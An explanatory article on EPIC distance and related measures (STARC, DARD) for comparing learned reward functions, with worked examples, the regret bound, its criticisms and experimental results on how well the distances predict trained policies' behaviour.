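# EPIC distance and the imitation library: reward-learning tools from the Center for Human-Compatible AI

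## Why learned reward functions are hard to judge

EPIC distance and the imitation library are research tools from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Both serve research on machines that learn from data what people want. EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, measures how far apart two reward functions are. A reward function is a rule that scores each step an agent takes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell were at Berkeley, Shane Legg was at DeepMind, and Jan Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. Gleave was also affiliated with DeepMind. The imitation library is open-source code for algorithms that learn rewards or behaviour from human data. CHAI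 (2019) announced it on 5 July 2019 as the work of Steven Wang, Gleave and Sam Toyer. *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version, and six of its ten authors gave FAR AI as an affiliation. Gleave is a co-founder of that non-profit and, according to Foresight's *Adam Gleave*, belonged to CHAI during a doctorate under Russell.

### Rewards, returns and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it rewards. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), uses the example of a bicycle on a short track. The track has four positions in a row and a goal just past the fourth. The four positions and the goal are the states, and the rider has two actions, forward and back. A transition is one step from a state s by an action a to a next state s′. The transition dynamics are the probabilities of reaching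 each next state from a given state and action. For example, forward might always work on a dry track but fail one time in five on ice. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives each transition a number, here −1 for an ordinary step and 100 for the step into the goal.

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Riding straight from the first position to the goal gives a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97 without discounting, and about 70 with γ = 0.9. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always ride forward", and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

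The reward for this track is easy to write down, but nobody can do the same for most real tasks. The ICLR slides for Gleave, Dennis and colleagues' *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* use the example of an app that decides when to send push notifications. The app can count clicks and replies, but there is no formula for whether the user was glad to be interrupted. Rewards that people do write by hand often lead to behavior they didn't intend. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a soccer robot whose designers add a bonus for getting the ball. The robot may then vibrate against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never try to score.

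Having a language model write the reward function has not removed the difficulty. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked one to write reward functions for setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to diabetes patients and driving on a highway. When they gave it an extremely detailed description of the desired reward function, the result was often no closer to that function than when they gave it no description.

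Reward learning means inferring the reward from data. The data are mainly demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, and comparisons, in which a person says which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Comparisons are often easier to collect. As Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writing a model answer to every request a chatbot might get is tedious, and picking the better of two answers is much easier. Demonstrations leave the reward underdetermined, because many reward functions would explain the same behaviour. A learned reward can therefore fit its data perfectly and still fail to match what the person wanted.

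### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

Researchers usually check a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method; a rollout is one run of a policy in its environment. In a benchmark, where researchers know the ground-truth reward, they can add up how much of it the trained policy receives. The practice goes back to the earliest work on inferring rewards from demonstrations, and Yu and colleagues still describe it as widely adopted.

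Rollout evaluation is slow. Gleave and colleagues' slides report that a rollout evaluation with three random seeds took just over four hours on a simple control task. Evaluation can be much harder outside a simulator, because a half-trained policy has to act in the real world. With such settings in mind, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead checked whether each learned reward ranked 500 recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions) in the same order as the ground-truth reward did. This method still required training, because the trajectories came from checkpoints of a policy that they had trained on the ground-truth reward.

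A bad result from the rollout method is also hard to interpret, because either the learned reward may be wrong or the training may have failed. Training depends on the algorithm, number of steps, batch size, learning rate and other choices, and a poor choice of any of these can produce a bad result even when the reward is correct. Gleave and colleagues call this a false negative. A similar problem occurs with language models, where a reward model, a network that scores answers, guides the training of a second network that writes them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that results can degrade significantly unless both networks come from the same base model. A chatbot may therefore perform poorly because the base models differ, even if the reward model captures human preferences well.

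False positives are the more worrying error, because people are unlikely to investigate a success. Suppose an agent can reach three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The agent instead learns a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. In training it goes to A, as the user wants, so the rollout method passes the reward. If the environment then changes so that A is out of reach, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state, even though B is available.

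If the user's true rewards for A, B and C are 10, 5 and 0, the agent loses 5 by going to C instead of B. This loss is its regret, the return given up by following one policy instead of a better one. More rollouts in the original environment would not have exposed the mistake, because an agent that can reach A never has to choose between B and C. Some researchers test in altered environments, but they have to guess which alterations will matter. The error is in the reward, and rollouts only test behaviour in the environments where they are run. The slides give "We learn rewards, not policies" as a reason to evaluate the reward itself.

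### Why subtraction does not work

Even when the ground-truth reward is known, the average gap between it and a learned reward over many transitions is a poor measure of how well the two agree. (The general version, the L^p distance, raises each gap to a power p before averaging and takes the p-th root afterwards.) Skalse (2025), in *STARC*, gives two reasons. Multiplying a reward by a large positive constant doesn't change how it ranks policies, but the distance between the original and the scaled reward can be arbitrarily large. And if a reward is scaled down almost to zero, its distance from its own negative is tiny, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

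The size of the difference between two reward functions doesn't show whether they favor the same behavior. On the bicycle track, multiplying every reward by ten changes the reward for the step into the goal by 900, but the best way to ride stays the same. If every reward is instead multiplied by 0.001, the resulting function and its negative never differ by more than 0.2, yet under the negative version the rider should stay away from the goal forever.

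Differences of scale are easy to remove by normalising both rewards before comparing them. A second kind of harmless difference, which is harder to see, comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise wander for a long time before finding the goal. Careless shaping changes the task. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that they had rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal without penalising it for driving away, and the cyclist went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Adding 3 to the reward for every forward step on the short track creates the same problem. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so each lap between two positions adds 1 to the total. Without discounting, the rider earns the most by repeating these laps forever and never reaching the goal.

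Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each transition the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. Let the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and let the goal also have 9. Without discounting, a step forward between positions gains 3 as before, but a step back now loses 3, so a lap returns −2, as it did under the original reward. The straight ride to the goal returns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, which is the old 97 plus 9. Every other route from the first position to the goal also gains 9, however many detours it takes, so the ranking of routes doesn't change.

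The general argument is one line of algebra. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted shaping terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the trajectory gets longer. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts but not on its actions.

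Episodes that stop after finitely many steps need some care, because γ^T Φ(s_T) does not shrink to zero. If the track also had a ditch with a potential of 500 where a ride could end, the shaping would reward the rider for crashing. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires every terminal state in a finite episode to have potential zero. The goal's potential of 9 does no harm on the original track only because all finished rides end there and there is no discounting.

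Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any addition other than potential shaping can lead to suboptimal policies in some environment, unless one assumes more about how the environment works. More changes are harmless when the dynamics are known, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But the agent that went to C failed because the environment changed, which is a good reason to prefer the smaller set that is harmless under any dynamics.

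That version gives the definition of equivalence that EPIC uses. Two rewards R_A and R_B are equivalent if, for some positive number λ and some bounded potential Φ,

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on every transition. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies wherever the agent starts and whatever the dynamics. The formula also covers adding a constant c to every reward when γ is below 1, since raising all potentials by c/(γ − 1) has that effect.

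Two rewards with the same optimal policies can differ in how easy they are to learn from. If the potential Φ(s) equals the best return obtainable from s, the agent hardly has to look ahead, whereas a badly chosen potential leads it to explore the wrong places. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) cites maze experiments in which a reward based on the shortest path to the goal worked better than one based on simple distance. This makes the rollout method's false negatives worse than they first appear, because two equivalent rewards can get different scores even with the same training procedure and settings.

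### What a distance between rewards has to do

A distance that treats equivalent rewards as equal must be zero between functions that look quite different. A metric, in the strict mathematical sense, is zero only between a thing and itself. A pseudometric drops that restriction but keeps the other rules: distances are never negative, each thing is at distance zero from itself, the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and going directly from x to z is never longer than going through y (the triangle inequality).

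The triangle inequality lets researchers bound a learned reward's error without querying the ground-truth reward each time, which helps when every query needs a person's judgement. They can build a stand-in that is easier to query and establish once that it lies within, say, 0.05 of the ground truth. A learned reward at distance 0.10 from the stand-in is then at most 0.15 from the ground truth. Outside benchmarks there is rarely any ground truth to compare with, so Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring learned rewards against each other and looking for clusters. They expect a large cluster to be more likely correct, since several methods arrived at similar answers. This inference depends on the methods being independent, because methods that all learned from the same misleading data may well agree on the same mistake.

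Saving compute is the main reason to evaluate a reward without rollouts, but benchmarks for language-model rewards already do this. They mostly report ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model scores the answer people preferred above the ones they rejected, which requires labels but no policy training. However, a high score may not lead to a good policy, a discrepancy that *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the "proxy gap". *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also disputes an assumption behind ranking accuracy and other existing measures, that every departure from the true reward does harm. Errors in different places affect training differently, and some may even help. This objection applies to any distance from the ground truth, since a distance can only count departures against a reward.

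A distance between reward functions also has to predict behaviour. If two rewards are close, a policy trained on one should do nearly as well under the other, including in untested environments. Skalse also asks that rewards leading to similar outcomes be close. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to be unaffected by reward shaping and scale, to require no policy training, and to bound regret even when the environment's dynamics change.

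## How EPIC distance is computed and what it guarantees

EPIC compares two reward functions by converting each to a standard form, which removes any potential shaping, and then measuring how closely the two standard forms correlate. Neither step uses the transition dynamics.

### Removing the shaping

Gleave and colleagues call the replacement canonicalisation. The researcher chooses a probability distribution over states, D_S, and another over actions, D_A. The canonical version of a reward R is then

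C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The lowercase letters stand for one particular transition. S and S′ are independent random draws from D_S, A is a random draw from D_A, and E is the average over all of these draws.

Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action to a random next state, and let M be the average of m over all states. The canonical reward C(R) is then R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM. The terms γm(s′) − m(s) are potential shaping with m as the potential, and γM is a constant, so R and C(R) have the same optimal policies.

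Suppose someone has shaped R with a potential Φ. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers the reward of every transition out of s by 1. It also lowers m(s) by 1, so subtracting m(s) undoes the change. Raising Φ(s′) by 1 adds γ to the reward for arriving at s′. It also lowers m(s′) by 1, so adding γm(s′) cancels that γ. The last term, −γM, removes any constant added to every reward. The cancellation is exact for any D_S and D_A, provided S and S′ come from the same distribution.

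An environment with two states, x and y, illustrates the arithmetic. In each state, one action leads to x and another leads to y. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the original reward is 1 for arriving at y and 0 for arriving at x. The second row of the table is this reward shaped with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 4. The third row is a different reward, which is 1 for staying in the same state.

| Reward | x to x | x to y | y to x | y to y |
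|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Staying put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canonical form of original and shaped | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Canonical form of staying put | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With uniform distributions, the shaped reward has m(x) = 1.5, m(y) = −2.5 and M = −0.5. The reward for the step from x to y therefore becomes 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 + 0.25 = 0.5. For the original reward, m is 0.5 in both states, and the same step's reward becomes 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5. The results for the other three transitions also match.

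The averages include transitions that may be impossible in the training environment, such as a jump across a maze. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because such transitions may become possible where the agent is deployed. They also recommend spreading D_S and D_A widely, so that an error in one transition's reward has little effect on the canonical values of the others. With 100 states, 4 actions and uniform distributions, an error of 1 in a single transition's reward changes the shaping that canonicalisation adds by at most about 0.0025.

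### Correlating the canonical rewards

The researcher also chooses a coverage distribution, which sets how much each transition counts in the comparison. If ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over that distribution, the EPIC distance is their Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.707 for no correlation and 1 for perfect opposition. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so this step removes differences of scale.

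The square root makes the Pearson distance satisfy the triangle inequality. Subtracting a reward's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns it into a vector of length 1, and the Pearson distance is half the straight-line distance between two such vectors. The correlation is undefined if a canonical reward is constant, as happens when the original reward consists only of shaping.

In the two-state example, with all four transitions equally likely, the original and shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.6 before canonicalisation, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.447 even though they are equivalent. Canonicalisation makes them identical, so their EPIC distance is 0. The reward for staying put is at a distance of 0.707 from both.

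### Estimating the distance from samples

Exact averages are feasible only when states and actions are few. For larger environments, Gleave and colleagues draw a batch of N_V transitions from the coverage distribution and a second batch of N_M state–action pairs from D_S and D_A. For each transition (s, a, s′) in the first batch, they estimate the canonical reward as

R(s, a, s′) + (γ/N_M) Σ R(s′, u, x) − (1/N_M) Σ R(s, u, x),

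where both sums run over the pairs (x, u) in the second batch, with x serving as the next state. They leave out the constant γM, because adding a constant doesn't affect a correlation. The last step is to compute the Pearson distance over the first batch.

The computation grows in proportion to N_V × N_M. Gleave and colleagues' standard setting of 32,768 samples in each batch takes about a billion evaluations of the reward function but only 65,536 steps in the environment. This suits learned rewards, since a small neural network takes little compute to evaluate, but it would be impractical for a reward that a person has to supply one judgement at a time.

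### The regret bound

A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Suppose that an agent follows a policy that is optimal for R_B, and R_A is the reward that matters. For finite sets of states and actions, Gleave and colleagues proved that its regret under R_A is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ × (1 − γ)⁻¹ × EPIC(R_A, R_B).

The norm ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the reward over transitions in the coverage distribution. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what optimal agents do. At every time step, the probability that either reward's optimal policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and there is no bound.

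The factor of 16 is the product of factors of 2, 2 and 4 from the proof. After both rewards are canonicalised and rescaled to norm 1, the average absolute gap between them is at most twice the EPIC distance. Multiplying by K bounds the gap along the transitions that a policy actually makes, and adding up the discounted steps contributes 1/(1 − γ). Regret involves two policies, which doubles the bound to 4K/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance. Undoing the rescaling multiplies this by ‖C(R_A)‖₂, which is at most 4‖R_A‖₂ because the canonical reward is a sum of four terms, none larger in norm than R_A.

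The bound is very loose. In the two-state example, the best policy for the original reward goes to y and stays there. Once in y, it makes the transition from y to y with probability 1, while the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of 1/4, so K is 4. The norm is √½, or about 0.707, and 1/(1 − γ) is 2, so the bound is about 90.5 times the EPIC distance. The best possible return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 and the worst is 0, so regret can never exceed 2. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below about 0.022, which requires a correlation above 0.999. For the reward for staying put, the bound on regret is 64, while the true regret is 2 if the agent starts in x and 0 if it starts in y.

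Some of this slack is avoidable. The canonical reward in the example has a norm of only 0.5, so stopping the proof before its last replacement gives a bound of 16 times the distance, which is informative when the distance is below 0.125. In bigger environments, K is the larger problem. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a grid of 100 squares on which an agent can move only to neighbouring squares, so there are fewer than 400 possible transitions among 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state. K can reach 40,000 under a uniform distribution over all the combinations, but stays below 400 if the distribution is restricted to the possible moves. Even with K at 400, the original bound for a reward like the one in the example would be informative only at distances below about 0.0002.

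In continuous environments, the guarantee also requires that rewards don't change abruptly between neighbouring transitions. Otherwise two rewards could differ enormously along the exact path of an optimal policy without affecting the EPIC distance, because a single path has zero probability under a continuous distribution. With this assumption and a coverage distribution that leaves no gaps, regret still shrinks to zero as the EPIC distance does. This limit is the useful part of the theory, because at distances typical of learned rewards, only experiments can show whether a smaller distance means better behaviour.

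### What the guarantee leaves out

The most detailed criticism of EPIC is in the 2024 paper on STARC metrics by Skalse, Gleave and four others. They mainly object that the bound grows with the size of the reward, even though what matters is the range of returns an agent can achieve. In the two-state example, shaping leaves every regret unchanged but raises the norm of the reward from 0.707 to 2.55. If R_A is the shaped version, the bound is therefore 3.6 times weaker for the same pair of tasks.

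The gap between size and range can be extreme. Suppose a fair coin determines each next state, whatever the agent does, with a reward of 1 for heads and -1 for tails. The agent can also press a button, which adds 0.01 under one reward function and subtracts 0.01 under another. The coin accounts for nearly all the variation in both rewards, so with uniform distributions their EPIC distance is only 0.005. But the agent controls only the button, and the two functions reward it with opposite signs, so an agent trained on the wrong one gets the lowest expected return possible. The EPIC bound still holds because the loss is tiny compared with the rewards from the coin. Skalse and co-authors proved that such pairs exist for any dynamics, with distances arbitrarily close to zero.

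EPIC can also fail in the opposite way, by assigning a large distance to two rewards that rank policies identically. Gleave and colleagues acknowledged that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well and regret is always zero. The STARC paper gives a stronger counterexample, with two rewards that rank all policies identically under every possible dynamics. Both rewards are zero except when the agent takes action a₁ in state s₁. The first is then 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and a small amount ε if it moves to s₂. The second is ε if the agent stays and 1 if it moves. The agent chooses only whether to take a₁, and the dynamics determine whether it then stays or moves. Under either reward, one policy is therefore better than another exactly when it takes a₁ in s₁ more often, with earlier occasions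 counting for more.

These two rewards differ by more than shaping and scaling, so their EPIC distance is above zero. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and all eight combinations equally likely, it is about 0.80, which is larger than the distance between two unrelated rewards. This doesn't contradict Ng and colleagues' converse theorem, which requires the optimal policies to change for at least one reward function, not for all of them.

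EPIC's definition allows the coverage distribution to differ from the one used for canonicalisation, but the proof of the regret bound treats the Pearson distance as half the distance between rescaled canonical rewards. Skalse and co-authors also point out that this is correct only if both steps use the same distribution, because otherwise the canonical rewards may not average to zero. Using the same distribution means drawing the next state independently of the current state and action, which includes the impossible transitions that make K large. Gleave and colleagues' advice to concentrate on plausible transitions therefore conflicts with their own proof. The error has a limited effect, because subtracting the leftover average shifts the reward by a constant and doesn't change how policies rank. The tighter bound, from before the proof's last replacement, still holds if the standard deviation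 of the canonical reward replaces its norm, but the last replacement, by 4‖R_A‖₂, does not.

### STARC metrics

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that take the transition dynamics into account. When the dynamics are fixed, rewards can differ in another way without changing any policy's expected return. For example, if an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, rewards of 1 and −1 for the two outcomes give the same expected return as rewards of 0 for both. The STARC paper calls this S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for different next states but keeps the expected reward of every action in every state the same. For fixed dynamics, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution.

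A STARC metric removes all three. The paper's most practical way to canonicalise a reward is value-adjusted levelling,

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

S′ is drawn from the real dynamics, given s and a. V(s) is the value function of a fixed policy, meaning the expected return from s when the agent follows that policy. The policy can be any one, even a random one, as long as it is the same for both rewards. Shaping with Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the value terms cancel the shaping, and averaging over S′ removes the redistribution. The metric then divides each canonical reward by its norm and measures the distance between the results. In the coin example, the results are exact opposites, so their distance is the greatest possible. The two rewards for taking a₁ are at distance zero.

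Skalse and co-authors proved that every STARC metric is sound and complete in finite environments. Both properties concern an agent that switches from one policy to another that R₂ ranks at least as high. Soundness means that the loss under R₁, as a fraction of the range of returns achievable under R₁, is at most a constant times the distance between R₁ and R₂. Completeness means that some such switch loses at least another constant times that distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, and they conclude that we should not expect to improve on STARC substantially.

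The paper's experiment shows that constant factors can matter a great deal in practice. The team generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. Most random rewards are almost unrelated, so the team also moved from one reward to the other in 16 small steps to get pairs that were close together. For each pair, they computed the regret between optimal policies as a share of the achievable range, then checked how well 223 measures tracked it. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778. DARD, an earlier variant of EPIC that uses the dynamics, reached 0.782, and the STARC metric with the same norm as EPIC reached 0.856. But STARC metrics ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 depending on the choice of norms, even though they are all equivalent in theory.

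The choice of norms also explains part of EPIC's lower correlation. When the team kept EPIC's canonicalisation but weighted the norms by the probability of each transition, the correlation rose as high as 0.830. Much of STARC's advantage over standard EPIC may therefore come from ignoring transitions that rarely or never happen.

### Fixed dynamics and the cost of value functions

The experiment measured regret in the same environments whose dynamics STARC had used, whereas EPIC is meant to compare rewards when the dynamics may change. In the coin example, a small distance is reasonable if the agent might someday influence the coin, because the two rewards agree about the outcome with by far the larger stakes. Skalse and co-authors reply that researchers can use the dynamics of whatever environment they want to test, and need only be able to sample from it. That works if they know where the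 agent will be deployed and can collect data there, but EPIC's guarantee is meant for cases where they can't. The STARC paper also strengthens that guarantee by extending the upper bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies, with a constant that doesn't depend on the dynamics.

Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the amount of computation STARC requires. They argue that estimating a value function, which is an iterative process, can be comparable in complexity to some methods of finding an optimal policy. Comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid that computation, so they find the use of value functions "somewhat contradictory". The objection is only partly right. Evaluating one fixed policy involves no search for a better one, so it avoids the failed searches that produce false negatives in the rollout method. But in a large environment it requires training a neural network for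 each reward, which EPIC never does.

Approximation can also make the result inaccurate. In a simulated robot-arm task called Reacher, Skalse and co-authors compared the ground-truth reward with a shaped copy. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, probably because noise can only add to a sum of absolute differences. The estimates still put four altered rewards in the expected order, from the shaped copy at 0.90 to the exact opposite at 1.71. Such estimates could be used to choose the best of several learned rewards, but not to tell whether it was equivalent to the ground-truth reward.

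## How well EPIC distance predicts behaviour in practice

The original experiments suggested that a smaller EPIC distance predicts better behaviour. Later work found learned rewards that EPIC ranks in the wrong order, and a large 2026 study found almost no link between EPIC distance and success.

### The original experiments

Gleave and colleagues started with hand-written rewards, for which they knew the right answers. In a small grid world, two rewards called Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to avoid a square with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27, although rollouts in a grid without slipping would have shown no difference.

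In a second task, PointMass, an agent moves along a line and tries to reach the origin. One reward is 1 near the origin and 0 elsewhere, and another is a shaped version of the first. The EPIC distance between these equivalent rewards was less than 0.001. The two baseline distances the team had devised were both more than 0.5.

The first baseline, episode return correlation (ERC), compares the total returns of the same episodes under two rewards. Shaping with a potential Φ adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of a long episode. If episodes start in different states, this term varies and can outweigh the rest of the return. Strongly shaping both rewards with the same potential therefore makes them look similar, and using opposite potentials makes them look opposed.

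The second baseline, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), compares two rewards by searching all the rewards equivalent to the first for the one closest to the second. In large environments, this search involves training a neural network and often misses the closest match. For two simulated robots, NPEC's estimates often exceeded 1, its theoretical maximum.

For a hopping robot, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between any reward for running and any reward for backflips, even when both rewarded movement in the same direction. ERC gave a smaller distance in those cases.

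The team also timed 25 comparisons among five PointMass rewards. A quick version of EPIC, with 4,096 samples per batch, took 17 seconds and gave 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. The standard version, repeated with 30 random seeds, took just under two hours. ERC took 23 minutes, NPEC took more than eight hours, and training three policies on each reward took about four hours.

The main test of whether reward distance predicts behaviour used PointMaze, in which the agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. The team learned four rewards from synthetic data based on the ground-truth reward. They learned one by regression on the true reward values and one from comparisons between short trajectories. They learned the other two from demonstrations using AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), with one depending only on the state and the other on the state and action.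 The team then trained nine policies on each reward and averaged their returns under the ground truth. They also trained policies on the same rewards in a second maze, where the wall had moved and blocked the old route.

| Reward | Distance, random rollouts | Distance, expert rollouts | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
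| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

In both mazes, the two rewards close to the ground truth produced good policies and the two distant ones produced bad policies. But four rewards in two widely separated groups can only show that EPIC distance separates good rewards from bad ones. Within each group, the distance was less informative. In the mixture column, the second AIRL reward is more than twice as far from the ground truth as the first, yet its policies did only slightly worse. In the new maze, the preference reward produced better policies than the regression reward, which was closer to the ground truth, and better policies than even the ground truth itself. Stronger evidence comes from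 checkpoints saved during reward learning, where distance and regret closely tracked each other.

The AIRL results also include a false positive. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and in the original maze those policies had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as policies trained on the ground truth. Anyone who judged the rewards only by these policies would have accepted both. Policies trained from scratch make different transitions, and the rewards were apparently wrong on those.

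### A reward built to fool the measure

The first three columns of distances differ only in their coverage distributions, which come from rollouts of a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. The learned rewards rank in the same order under all three. However, Gleave and colleagues built a fifth reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. Mirage equals the ground-truth reward except near one distant spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the true goal.

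Policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, about as bad as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. Yet under random rollouts, Mirage's distance from the ground truth was only 0.017 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.035), so it looked better than the regression reward. Random rollouts seldom reach the spot where its reward differs from the ground truth. Expert rollouts head straight for the goal, and they gave a distance of 0.00005. The mixture of random and expert rollouts gave a distance of 0.397, because it often gets round the wall and then strays from the goal.

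No test that treats the reward as a black box can detect an error on transitions it never samples. Poor coverage can also give a good reward a high distance. When the team confined random rollouts to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 0.705, close to the 0.707 that indicates no correlation. They recommend covering plausible transitions broadly without including many impossible ones, such as teleporting.

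### Learned rewards on impossible transitions

Even if the coverage distribution follows that advice, canonicalisation still averages over impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written reward usually has a sensible value for such transitions, but a neural network trained on real ones may return almost any number.

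The effect appeared in Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task, and in Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers between moving obstacles. In Reacher, with random rollouts, the EPIC distance from the ground truth was 0.165 for the preference reward and 0.182 for the regression reward. Policies trained on these rewards achieved returns of 32.8 and 82.3 respectively, compared with 82.4 for the ground truth. Sampling noise could explain the order of two distances this close, but EPIC clearly failed to separate a good reward from a bad one.

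Another test supports their explanation. Wulfe and colleagues trained a second regression reward on shuffled data that included the kinds of impossible transitions EPIC uses. Its EPIC distance was 0.027, but policies trained on it had a return of 80.4, slightly lower than with the ordinary regression reward. In Bouncing Balls, the same change in training data cut the distance from 0.690 to 0.014 and left the returns almost unchanged. The team had chosen the input features in Bouncing Balls to make the problem likely, so the size of that effect may not be typical.

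The fault hardly affected the original PointMaze experiment. Wulfe and colleagues point out that the true reward there doesn't depend on the next state, so learned rewards tend not to depend on it either, and an impossible next state has little effect.

Their remedy, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

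Here S′ is a state that the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one that it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels exactly. Only the last term can involve an impossible transition, because it goes from S′ to S″ but S″ was chosen to be reachable from s′. S′ and S″ are usually near each other, though. DARD then computes the Pearson distance as EPIC does. It requires a simulator or a learned model of the dynamics, and it assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same in deployment.

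DARD ranked the two Reacher rewards correctly, with the regression reward at 0.050 and the preference reward at 0.064. The difference is several times the sampling error, but it does not reflect how large the gap in returns was, with one reward's policies earning two and a half times as much as the other's.

DARD works poorly when a single step barely changes the reward, because subtracting the rewards of neighbouring transitions removes most of the signal and leaves the noise. In PointMaze with random rollouts, the DARD distance between a regression reward and the ground truth was 0.195, while the EPIC distance was 0.015. Making each time step five times longer reduced the DARD distance to 0.016. DARD's advantage in Reacher comes from an environment adapted to suit it, since Wulfe and colleagues had already lengthened the time steps there and added a bonus for reaching the goal so that nearby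 transitions would have different rewards.

Neither distance fully explains the PointMaze returns. Wulfe and colleagues couldn't exactly reproduce the returns that Gleave and colleagues had reported for learned rewards. Policies trained on their regression reward returned −8.0, compared with −4.7 for policies trained on the ground-truth reward, even though that regression reward's EPIC distance was smaller than in the original paper.

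### Rewards known only from samples

EPIC and DARD both assume that the researcher can get the reward for any transition, but recorded data may include rewards only for observed transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues show that each missing transition distorts the average in the usual EPIC estimate, because the estimate divides the sum of observed rewards by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing.

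In simulations with eight states, each transition had a constant reward of 1 plus random shaping. The canonical reward should be 0 whatever the shaping, and it was when every transition was present. With about a third of transitions missing, the canonical value of one transition had a standard deviation of 2.84 across simulations. With about 77% missing, the standard deviation was 7.36, so the leftover shaping was far larger than the reward itself.

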